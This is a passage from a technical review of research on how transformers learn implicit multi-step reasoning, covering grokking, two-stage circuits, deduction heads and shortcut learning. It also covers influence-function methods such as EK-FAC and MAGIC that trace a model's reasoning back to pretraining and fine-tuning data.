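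Both mechanisms fit the training data, so something other than the training answers must favour the general one. Wang and colleagues propose storage. A memorising circuit has to hold every atomic fact and every inferred fact in the training set. The general circuit holds the atomic facts in its lower layers and a second copy, in its upper layers, of those that serve as a second step. It never needs more than twice the number of atomic facts. With 40,000 atomic facts, the counts are:

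| Ratio φ | Inferred facts in training | Items to memorise | Items in the general circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19,000 | 59,000 | at most 59,000 |
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | at most 80,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | at most 80,000 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 724,000 | at most 80,000 |

At 7.2, memorising takes about 314,000 items, nearly four times as many as the general circuit takes. At 0.5, the general circuit takes only slightly fewer items than memorising, or no fewer. Doubling the number of entities doubles both counts, which would explain why dataset size made no difference.

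Storing fewer items helps only if training favors solutions that store less. Weight decay, a standard part of the training procedure, does this by shrinking all weights slightly at every step, which makes a solution that needs large weights in many places harder to maintain. If the storage argument is right, stronger weight decay should speed up grokking. It did, and weaker weight decay slowed grokking down.

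The researchers describe the circuit for only one ratio, so the link between the data and the circuit is partly inferred. The accuracy curves show only that the right answers came sooner at higher ratios. A plausible explanation is that the same circuit formed sooner.

### Facts that cannot serve as a second step

The same account explains the failure on out-of-distribution facts. Training only pushes the network to copy a fact into its upper layers if the fact serves as the second step of some deduction. The 2,000 set-aside facts never do, so the second lookup fails. On questions that use these facts, the vectors in layer 5 contained the right bridge entity and relation, so the failure must come later.

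In one of two tests of this explanation, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer whose upper four layers reuse the weights of its lower four, so that anything stored for the first lookup is also available for the second. The network began to answer out-of-distribution questions correctly, though much later than in-distribution ones.

Ordinary transformers were also trained to compare two entities on an attribute such as age. The two lookups are independent, so the lower layers retrieve both values in parallel and the upper layers compare them. The network therefore needs to store each fact only once. After grokking, it could also compare entities whose values had appeared in training only as isolated facts.

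In a harder version of this task, the training data never stated the values for some entities and included only some of their comparisons with others. The network still compared pairs of these entities correctly 99.3% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%. It also got most of the missing values right when queried for them directly. So a network can store a fact that no training example states, if enough examples depend on it.

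### Three phases, and an intermediate answer without a use

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used the same number of facts (40,000) and the same ratio (7.2) as this experiment but tested the two steps separately. A question could draw its first fact, its second fact, both or neither from the set-aside 5%. Training went through three phases. The network first memorised its examples, then answered new combinations of in-distribution facts, and much later also answered questions whose first fact came from the set-aside group. It never answered questions whose second fact came from that group. The earlier experiment couldn't have revealed the third phase, because its out-of-distribution questions took both facts from the set-aside group.

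The two steps differ partly because information in a transformer flows only forward, from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at r₁ is therefore the same whether the text is the atomic fact "h, r₁" or the beginning of the question "h, r₁, r₂", so training on an atomic fact also trains the first step of every deduction that starts with it. It doesn't train the second step in the same way, because that step takes place at another position and in later layers.

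Ye and colleagues removed different parts of the training data to see what each contributed. A network trained only on inferred facts, without atomic facts, still generalised to new in-distribution questions, but later than a network trained on both. The researchers also deleted every training question that used certain facts as the second step, while keeping questions that used them as the first step. The network then failed on test questions that needed those facts as the second step, but did as well as before on the rest. Adding the same facts back as isolated statements did not help. The more often a fact occurred as a second step, the earlier the network could use it as one.

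The third phase appeared when 80% of atomic facts were in-distribution, but not at 50% or 30%. It also did not appear when the researchers removed the in-distribution atomic facts and kept the set-aside ones. In a longer version with three steps, again only the first step could use a set-aside fact.

Logit lens results showed that an intermediate answer can be present in a network without contributing to the final one, so finding one inside a finished model is not enough to show that the model reasons with it. In the memorising phase, when the network could answer almost no new questions, the correct bridge entity could already be read from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases with an in-distribution first fact. In the second phase, the figure for set-aside first facts was 81.3%, although the network still failed on those questions.

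To test whether the network uses the layer-5 vector, Ye and colleagues moved it from one question into another. If the vector works as the entity "Michelle", the network should answer the new question as if it were about Michelle. This almost never worked in the memorising phase and often worked later. As accuracy rose, vectors for the same entity, taken from different questions, came to point in similar directions, and Ye and colleagues attribute the change to this alignment. A simpler explanation fits the early failures equally well. If the second stage doesn't exist yet, no vector can produce the right answer, however well formed. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rise in accuracy did not closely follow the alignment of the vectors, and Ye and colleagues conclude that alignment is necessary but not enough.

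Being able to use a fact also differs from being able to state it. In one run, the researchers withheld the in-distribution atomic facts but trained a network on questions that depended on them. At first the network learned to state some of the withheld facts when asked directly, but it later lost this ability while its accuracy on two-step questions kept rising.

### Closing the gap by changing the data

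If a missing second copy causes the failure, changing the data might supply it. Venuto and Venuto (2026) tried this in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* with an unmodified architecture. They presented each atomic fact twice, once in its usual form "b, r₂, t" and once as "placeholder, b, r₂, t". The placeholder is a meaningless token that shifts the fact by one position, so that r₂ appears where it would in a two-step question. The additional examples contain no deductions.

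On a small set of 200 entities, where each entity has all 20 relations, the network went on to answer every out-of-distribution question. Without the shifted facts, accuracy stayed near zero. The researchers then removed parts of the new data:

- With only the set-aside facts in shifted form, out-of-distribution accuracy did not recover.
- With all in-distribution facts but only some of the set-aside facts in shifted form, it recovered partly.
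- With all facts in shifted form but no two-step examples, the network failed on in-distribution questions too.

These results refine the finding that a second step needs exact exposure. A fact that never takes part in a deduction in training can still become usable in the second step, as long as the network also sees the shifted format for facts that do take part in deductions. The format apparently connects the two groups of facts.

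On the original 2,000 entities, out-of-distribution accuracy rose but had not reached 100% when training ended, and partial exposure had no visible benefit. Venuto and Venuto chose the intervention because of the two-stage circuit, and its success supports that explanation. However, they measured only accuracy and did not check whether the retrained network uses the circuit for the set-aside facts.

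### Raising the ratio in text from Wikipedia

Real text states many facts but contains few conclusions drawn from them. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) estimates that 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, has about 0.5 two-step deductions per atomic fact. The paper also shows that in a large random network of facts, this ratio cannot exceed the average number of facts per entity. A corpus with only one or two facts about most entities therefore can't reach a high ratio, however many entities it covers.

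The researchers used a language model to generate more facts and questions in the same style. For questions that compare two places, they expanded 120 facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions, or 8 questions per fact. For questions that chain two or more facts, they expanded 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions, or 6.25 per fact. They then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch.

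The paper's headline accuracy of 95–100% holds for only part of the test. With the new data, accuracy on comparisons with out-of-distribution facts rose from 59% to 96%. On chained questions, out-of-distribution accuracy rose only from 3% to 7%, while in-distribution accuracy was 93%. This contrast would be expected from the invented data, since comparing needs one copy of each fact and chaining needs two. When the facts were embedded in full paragraphs, accuracy on out-of-distribution comparisons improved only modestly.

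Abramov and colleagues attribute the result to the higher ratio. But the new data also made the training set many times larger, from 180 to 9,000 examples for comparisons, and a network can learn little from 180 examples. A control with 9,000 examples at the old ratio would separate the two effects.

### Deduction from statements in the prompt

In the experiments so far, the network has to remember its premises, but most logic problems put them in the prompt, so the network can't have memorised them. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in trees. Each prompt lists, in random order, the 15 connections of a 16-node tree, then names a goal and the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal. If we read each connection as a rule, the task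 becomes a search for a chain of implications.

The first step is the hard part. Suppose the root, 4, has two children, 8 and 13, and the goal is 9. The path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, but nothing about 8 itself shows that it leads to 9, so the network has to work out most of the path before it writes anything. A transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights learned to do this from 150,000 trees, and it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of unseen trees.

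It works backwards from the goal, where there is never a choice, because every node has only one parent:

1. In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent onto the position of its child, so that the position of 9 in "5 → 9" also contains 5. It also copies the goal, 9, to the last position in the prompt.
2. In the second layer, the head at the last position looks for the connection that ends in 9 and copies its parent, 5.
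3. The next layers do the same for 5, 2 and 8, one step per layer, until they reach the root.

Brinkmann and colleagues call these components deduction heads. Unlike an induction head, which copies what followed an earlier match, a deduction head copies what came before it. To test this, they replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the corresponding height above the goal. If the output encodes only that node, the swap should not affect performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed nearly as well as it had before the swap.

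This method can handle at most five steps because the first of the network's six layers only prepares the connections. For longer paths, the network also traces partial paths upward from several other nodes at once and stores them at otherwise unused positions, such as commas. The last layers join them to the path that leads up from the goal. Patching the stored partial paths had little or no effect when the full path was up to five steps long, but a large effect when it was longer. As a fallback for cases that neither method covers, the network favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This is a good guess in these data because a tree with 16 nodes and a very long path has few other branches.

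### Training on written steps or on verdicts alone

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025, revised 2026) varied whether the training examples include the reasoning steps. In their main task, a prompt gives five rules, such as K→F, C→D, B→C, A→B and D→E, and asks whether A→E follows. One version of the training data includes the chain (A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E) before the verdict, while the other includes only the verdict.

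When the reasoning steps were written out, a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLP layers reached about 100% accuracy on unseen problems after training on only 3,072 examples. There are about 469 billion possible problems, so memorization can't explain this accuracy. Only about a fifth of the runs reached it within 250 epochs (passes through the data), but a larger network succeeded in four fifths of its runs.

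The circuit consists mainly of attention heads that work like induction heads. After the network writes "A→", attention goes to the A in the list of rules and retrieves B. After the next comma, it goes to the rule that starts with B. In both cases, over 99% of the attention falls on the right position. An induction head by itself only copies, but a network that writes out its steps can chain these copies into a deduction. Evidence about induction heads is therefore somewhat relevant to deduction, at least in a format this rigid.

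The parts of the circuit formed one after another. In one run, after 30 epochs, the heads could handle only the first rules of a chain. After 50 epochs, the network wrote all the steps correctly, but its final answer was right only 54.7% of the time, close to chance. The part that checks whether the chain reaches its target formed about 15 epochs later.

When trained on verdicts alone, a network with six layers and eight heads learned its training set of up to 150,000 examples almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new problems. Maltoni and Ferrara see this as memorising, though they note that a network of this depth could in principle follow the chain from layer to layer. The lack of written steps seems to explain the failure, but the result might also depend on how long they trained the network. The network of Wang and colleagues looked like a pure memoriser when it had just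 fitted its data, and it needed about 50 times as many training steps to generalise.

The order of the steps also matters. A two-layer network reached only 54% on paths from root to goal after 50 epochs. It reached 99.7% after two epochs when the same paths ran from goal to root, because each written node then determines the next one. A six-layer network can learn the root-to-goal order. The written path helps because its last nodes are close to the goal and easy to predict, so the network learns these first and the more distant ones later.

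### When a shortcut forms instead of a rule

In an earlier version of their data, Maltoni and Ferrara built the invalid problems by breaking the chain with an additional letter. To their surprise, a small network trained only on verdicts solved these problems without any induction heads. It had learned to count the distinct letters in the prompt, since invalid problems always contained one more than valid ones.

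Maltoni and Ferrara found a subtler flaw in the program that Brinkmann and colleagues used to generate trees. Away from the main path, it added nodes in numerical order, so each child there had a higher number than its parent. When tested only on whether a goal was reachable, networks trained on such trees scored 80–90%. After Maltoni and Ferrara corrected the program, scores fell to 50–60%. The backward search did not depend on the flaw, and a network trained on corrected trees still wrote 99.9% of paths correctly.

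Both flaws came from how the data was generated, and an older study gives a reason to doubt that more care could remove all such flaws. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave BERT, a language model from 2018, lists of facts and rules and asked whether a statement follows. BERT had already been pretrained on ordinary text, so this was not training from scratch, but the researchers controlled all of the logic problems. They also showed that the architecture was adequate by constructing a set of weights by hand with which it solves every problem in the set.

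One of the two methods for generating problems picks facts and rules at random, then works out which statements follow. The other first decides which statements are true, then picks facts and rules that agree with this. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but with different frequencies. The table gives accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a problem requires.

| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
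|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 80.3% | 55.2% |

A model that had learned the rules of inference would not be affected by how often each kind of problem occurs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's reliance on statistical clues, and they argue that some of these clues follow from logic itself. Adding a rule to a problem can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true", however they are generated. Researchers can balance the data for the number of rules, but many other clues exist, and removing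 them all at once is impractical.

They conclude from this that learning to reason from data is difficult in general. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because BERT trained only on true-or-false answers. A network can use the number of rules to predict those answers better than by guessing, but that number is almost no help in choosing which rule to write down next. Maltoni and Ferrara's experiments succeeded with written steps, which suggests that the form of BERT's training examples was part of the problem.

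### Complexity and diversity of the examples

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied grammar instead of logic, but their design shows which property of the data leads to a rule and which to a shortcut. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Both give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The two methods give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", because the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't", belongs to the inner clause. The training questions never included such a sentence.

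The networks also practised copying statements word for word, and the researchers varied only these statements. All of the networks scored 100% on questions like those in training. But when none of the copied statements had a clause inside the subject, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing", all 50 networks failed to learn the grammatical rule. When all of the statements had such a clause, most networks learned the rule and applied it to questions. The copied statements thus determined how the networks handled questions, although they contained no example of the answer. Someone counting relevant training documents could easily miss this influence.

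The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. With a fixed number of training examples, networks that saw fewer than five structures in the copied statements learned the rule only for those structures, while networks that saw 50 or more reliably learned it in general. Between 5 and 20, accuracy on the decisive sentences swung up and down during training. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues made 99% of the copied statements simple and varied the structures in the remaining 1%. With more variety, the networks applied the shortcut more consistently. Variety therefore favours learning a general method over memorising, and the complexity of the examples determines whether that method is the rule or the shortcut.

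Similar thresholds appear in other tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by 8 to 1,024 random processes, each with its own probabilities of one symbol following another. Throughout training, the models' predictions closely matched one of four ideal strategies, two that rely on memorised processes and two that work for new ones. Kawata and colleagues' proof about varied spacing concerns the same kind of choice between memorising and generalising.

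### From invented facts to web text

One difference between web text and these data that affects the conclusions is repetition. At a ratio of 7.2, Wang and colleagues' network trained on its 314,000 examples more than a thousand times before it generalised almost perfectly, whereas developers of large models use most documents once or a few times. Popular facts recur in many documents, so a large model may still get enough practice with them, but it will not with rare facts. Grokking in the strict sense may therefore be uncommon in pretraining. The effect of the ratio does not depend on grokking, however, because at a ratio of 18 the network generalised almost without delay.

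The ratio is harder to apply to a real corpus. In the invented data, it is nearly the same for all relations, and every fact has one fixed form. In web text, some relations occur in many explanations and others only in lists, and a sentence may state a conclusion without its premises. An average over the whole corpus would be little help in judging whether a model can reason with a particular kind of fact, so Abramov and colleagues define the ratio separately for each relation.

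Some evidence from large models agrees with the two-stage circuit. According to Venuto and Venuto, Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that pretrained models also identify the bridge entity in early layers and take the second step later. Moving a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one corrected the answers to up to 66% of the questions a model had failed, as expected if the needed fact was stored in layers the computation had already passed. However, the small networks in *A Implies B* worked differently from Mistral and Gemma, so a circuit found in a small network may not exist in a large one.

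Chance also affects what a network learns. When Qin and colleagues trained networks on the same mix of simple and complex sentences, the networks generalized differently depending only on their random starting weights and the order of examples. Among the runs that stabilized, some applied the grammatical rule to every test sentence and others to none. Web text also mixes simple and complex sentences. If large models behave the same way, a developer who trains one model with code and one without could find a difference in reasoning that the code did not cause. Accuracy on familiar questions would not reveal the problem, because it was perfect in every one of Qin and colleagues' runs.

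## Tracing a model's answers back to training documents

Researchers can delete one kind of example from a small network's training data, retrain the network and see what changes. Doing this for every document in a large model's corpus would take billions of training runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of removing a document with influence functions, which need only the trained model and the documents.

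### From one document to a change in an answer

Influence functions come from statistics. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

Let θ stand for all of a model's weights and L(z_i, θ) for its loss on document z_i, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. Training on N documents looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

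J(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i L(z_i, θ)

Now give one document, z_m, a little extra weight ε. Training would then minimise J(θ) + ε L(z_m, θ), and the best weights would shift to θ(ε). An ε of 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of the document, and −1/N amounts to removing it. Four steps lead from this shift to the model's answer:

1. At a minimum the gradient, which is the slope with respect to every weight, is zero. So ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z_m, θ(ε)) = 0.
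2. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z_m, θ) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
3. Solving for the shift gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ).
4. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of z_m on f is −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ).

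For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and increasing it raises f at a rate of 3 and lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2. If H is 4, the influence is −3 × (1/4) × (−2) = 1.5. With 1,000 training documents, adding a second copy of this one would raise the log-probability of the answer by about 1.5/1,000 = 0.0015. If H is 40, the influence is only 0.15, because the loss over the training data rises more steeply as the weight moves from its trained value, so the extra copy shifts the weight less.

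Without H, the formula would only compare two gradients, which takes much less computation. But Grosse and colleagues found this shortcut less accurate, and the texts it ranked highest had no noticeable relation to the question.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that makes about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the layers as independent, giving each one its own, smaller matrix. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, this matrix would have (MP)² entries. EK-FAC builds it from an M × M matrix, which records how the inputs vary together, and a P × P matrix, which does the same for the gradients at the outputs. These two matrices are easy to invert. EK-FAC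 then corrects the approximation by measuring the curvature on real data along each of the directions the two matrices define. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, EK-FAC replaces about 4.5 quadrillion entries with about 350 million.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, which is not true of language models. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a related matrix that always has an inverse. The formula then describes only how the finished weights would move to fit the document better if they had to stay close to their present values and predictions. They expect this version to miss abrupt changes during training, including "the formation of complex circuits".

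They also compute influence only through the MLP layers and treat the attention heads as fixed. As a rough indication of how much accuracy this loses, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy score of 0.612 for EK-FAC on a very small transformer, and 0.523 when the method covers only the MLP layers.

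### Forty facts and forty calculations

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to test whether models reason by retrieving stored answers or by applying a general procedure. If a model retrieves answers, each question should depend on a few documents specific to that question, whereas if it applies a procedure, the same documents should help with many questions of one kind.

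The researchers studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, which share the same pretraining data. Computing gradients for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens, about 2.5 billion tokens, spread evenly over the training run.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. Both models had the same 20 reasoning questions about the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the 7B model and linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91, for the 35B model. The researchers chose tasks on which the models were right at least 80% of the time. They calculated influence on the whole response, including the chain of thought, and divided it by −log p(response | prompt) to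 make long and short responses comparable.

Training examples that affect a response's probability may not affect the model's accuracy. To check, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and trained again. Accuracy was 57% after removing random examples and 38% after removing those with the highest influence. This supports the method for fine-tuning, but a similar check on pretraining would have taken far too much compute.

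### Shared influence within a task

For every pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents. In the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions. Because slope questions also look alike, the researchers added control questions that need no reasoning. One states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope. The average correlation between its scores and those of the real slope questions was 0.05.

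The table shows how many of the 190 question pairs within each task had a higher correlation than any pair combining a question from that task with one that needs no reasoning.

| Model and task | Pairs above this threshold | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, arithmetic | 84 | 0.96 |
| 7B, slopes | 120 | 0.88 |
| 35B, slopes | 138 | 0.96 |
| 35B, linear equations | 34 | 0.95 |

Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation between linear equations to surface features. Layout also matters for slope questions. The correlation was 0.89 between two solutions by the 35B model that differed only in their numbers, but 0.55 between two by the 7B model that followed the same steps with different line breaks. Layout can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation between two control questions never exceeded 0.38, even when their wording was nearly identical. But much of each response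 is standard phrasing, such as "Therefore, the slope of the line passing through the points", and a document can raise the response's probability by making such phrases more likely without helping with the calculation.

### Answers and procedures in the top documents

The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. In the 7B model's rankings, they found the answer for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of reasoning questions. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and 0%. A reasoning answer counted as found even if its steps appeared in separate documents, for example 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

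At least some of the missing answers were in the sample but ranked low. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents that contained the result of a step but ranked below the top 500. One question had a full answer spread over two documents, at ranks 896,542 and 4,997,351. The difference between arithmetic and factual questions is still one of degree. For the 7B model, 9 of the 43 documents found to contain the result of a step were in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of the 73 documents that answered a factual question. For the 35B model, the counts were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17, but these numbers are small, and some of the documents were found by searching the top of the ranking in the first place.

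Documents that explain a procedure appeared near the top much more often. For the slope questions, the top 100 included a method for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the 7B model and in all 20 for the 35B model. One such document is a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points and computes

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

Another is a multiple-choice mathematics question with this formula as the correct answer. Neither document contains the numbers in the questions the models were asked. Ruis and colleagues found seven documents that give the method in code and 13 in equations. For arithmetic, a page of exercises on the order of operations was among the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 questions.

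On average, single documents also had less influence on reasoning responses than on factual ones, and their influence varied less from question to question, as one would expect if reasoning draws on many interchangeable documents. A result from the 35B model fits this explanation less well. Its top documents held a somewhat larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, even though one would expect a few documents to dominate for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they say the difference may also be noise.

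### Code among the helpful and the harmful documents

StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming, was about ten times as common among the documents that most influenced reasoning as in the pretraining data. At the very top of the rankings, it was 50 times as common for the 7B model and 62 times as common for the 35B model. Other code was about twice as common as in the pretraining data.

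Almost the same pattern appeared at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that lower the probability of the model's response. Code can therefore strongly raise or lower the probability of these responses, and the rankings do not show whether a model trained without code would reason worse. StackExchange and code were also over-represented for the control questions, which require no reasoning, so some of code's influence may come from its effect on how the models write about numbers.

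### Did the sample miss the decisive documents?

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from documents that demonstrate a procedure, but they acknowledge that the documents that matter most for reasoning might be so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed them. All the sampled documents would then have low influence on reasoning, even though the models might still be retrieving answers from text outside the sample.

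They consider this unlikely because the top documents are plainly relevant, answers within the sample rank low, and the correlations mostly disappear for control questions. These points show that procedural documents have some influence, but a document outside the sample could still have more. The most convincing reply is that a model would hardly need rare documents to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers, since examples appear all over the web. That wouldn't apply to a rarer skill, such as writing formal proofs.

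The two models also rank documents differently. Across the 36 questions given to both, the average correlation between the influence scores of the 7B and 35B models was 0.02, and for slope questions alone it was 0.03. Ruis and colleagues connect this with Grosse and colleagues' finding that the top documents for their smallest model shared words with the question, while those for their largest model were related to it by theme. On this view, a larger model learns the same task from different text. But the difference could also mean that any single document's score depends heavily on the training run.

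### Reasoning traces in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can retrain a model to test what influence scores predict. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, measured how much training examples influenced the average log-probability of correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. They first fine-tuned the base model Llama 3 8B on a mixture of short mathematics solutions and code. Examples from the same field as the problems had the most influence, but some code examples scored high for mathematics and some mathematics examples scored high for code. Harder mathematics problems had more influence than easier ones on both mathematics and code.

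The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Hard mathematics and coding problems had the most influence on mathematics, while easy coding problems had the most influence on coding. To test this, the researchers replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones, keeping the training set the same size. They also tried the opposite replacements. They measured performance on two years of AIME, a school mathematics competition, and on MATH-500 and the coding test LiveCodeBench.

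| Training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |

The first change doubled the AIME 2024 score, a result Kou and colleagues emphasise, but each AIME year has only 30 problems, so the model solved about three more. The reverse change also raised both AIME scores. In a 14B model, both changes raised the AIME 2025 score from 13.3% to 23.3%. The coding results are more consistent, since the reverse change lowered the LiveCodeBench score in both models.

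The researchers measured a sentence's influence as the score of the full training example minus its score without that sentence. Passages containing a search for another method after the right answer had been reached had positive influence on mathematics and code, although earlier work had treated them as wasted effort. Removing all such passages and retraining lowered the MATH-500 score from 77.2% to 73.8% and the LiveCodeBench score from 33.8% to 32.0%. The cuts also shortened the training traces, which may account for part of the drop.

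The most influential single tokens in mathematics traces were words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In code traces they were headings, function definitions and other markers of structure. Openings such as "Okay, so I" also scored high. In an experiment by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, a similar opening was enough to raise a base model's mathematics score. Such tokens may be influential because they elicit reasoning the model already learned in pretraining, rather than because they teach it to reason. An influence score does not distinguish these two effects, since both make a correct answer more probable.

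### Regions of the Olmo 3 corpus

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied the pretraining data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They found the influence scores of single documents too noisy to show which text supports which ability, so they sorted the documents into 24 topics and 24 formats and added up the influence in each of the 576 combinations of topic and format.

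Two of the four tests represent reasoning: SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The other two, the social-science and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) parts of MMLU, represent knowledge. Social and STEM reasoning drew on clearly different regions of the corpus, more so than social and STEM knowledge did.

The researchers then used unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights to reduce what it retains of chosen text. Unlearning a topic with high influence, such as literature for SocialIQA, lowered the score on the matching test more than their random baselines did. Unlearning caused similar selective losses in two other models with public training data, Comma and DCLM-Baseline, but the map of influential regions differed between corpora.

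Unlearning makes this stronger evidence than a ranking alone, and Matlin and colleagues call it partial causal validation. It shows that a trained model's performance depends on what it retains from certain text, but not that a model trained without that text would lack the ability, because another part of the corpus might have taught it instead. The tests also cover broad abilities and don't measure deduction separately.

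### Attribution while arithmetic is being learned

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026) tested attribution against retraining while small models were learning to calculate. They trained models with 86 and 152 million weights from scratch on equal parts web text and artificial arithmetic. The training problems included single operations and chains that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. They tested the models on 200 add-then-multiply problems, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The 152M model solved all 200 a third of the way through training.

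Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through the updates made to the model's weights during training to calculate how the final loss would have changed if each block of text had counted slightly more or less. It doesn't need the Hessian. To check the scores, the researchers removed 1% of the blocks, retrained from the same starting point and compared the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. They repeated this 48 times for each stretch of training. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predictions put the changes in exactly the right order.

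In the 152M model, the median correlation over stretches of 100 steps was 0.86 when the skill first appeared and 0.99 in three other stretches before and after. Over a full run of the 86M model, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. After the researchers capped these numbers, the correlation was about 0.2, which is close to chance. The method is exact for very small changes, but it could not predict the effect of removing data from a whole training run.

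The rankings of single blocks also changed between runs. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks correlated at between −0.01 and 0.09. This may be another reason Cohere's two models disagreed, since they came from separate training runs as well as differing in size. The comparison is only suggestive, because MAGIC is a different method from EK-FAC, but it is a reason to trust patterns across kinds of text more than any list of top documents.

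Patterns across kinds of text did repeat between runs. The arithmetic came in four forms: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, explanations in words, and traces written as code. While the skill was developing, worked examples and isolated facts mostly appeared more than twice as often as expected among the most helpful 5% of blocks. They were overrepresented by about the same amount among the most harmful 5%, and their average effect was close to zero. Ruis and colleagues found the same pattern for code. In this study, the researchers could measure the overall benefit of each kind of text by deleting it.

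They continued training the 152M model from the point where the skill appeared. With random blocks removed, it solved 148 problems on average. It solved none without worked examples and 126 without isolated facts. Without code traces it solved 139, which is not a statistically reliable loss over three runs. Code traces were also somewhat over-represented at both ends of the ranking, so a type of data can show this pattern whether its overall benefit is large or hardly any.

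Even the result for worked examples has two possible explanations. A model trained without them might be unable to combine the two operations, or it might be unable to write the solution in the required form, since worked examples were the only training text in the format of the test. The models depended heavily on format, and some reached 99% on arithmetic in a familiar notation but at most 2% on the same problems in ordinary English.

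### Code before mathematics

Lee and colleagues also trained two 86M models, one first on 300 million tokens of code and the other first on 300 million tokens of web text, with no arithmetic problems in either. Both models then trained on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model that started with code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one that started with web text solved 26.

Code seems to have made the skill faster to learn without being necessary for it. In runs that continued for 600 steps from checkpoints just before the skill improved sharply, with random blocks removed, models that had started with web text solved 129.5 problems on average, and those that had started with code solved 160.5. The experiment doesn't show what code contributed. It might have formed a component that keeps track of changing values, or only made the models familiar with the symbols and rigid layout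 of the arithmetic problems.

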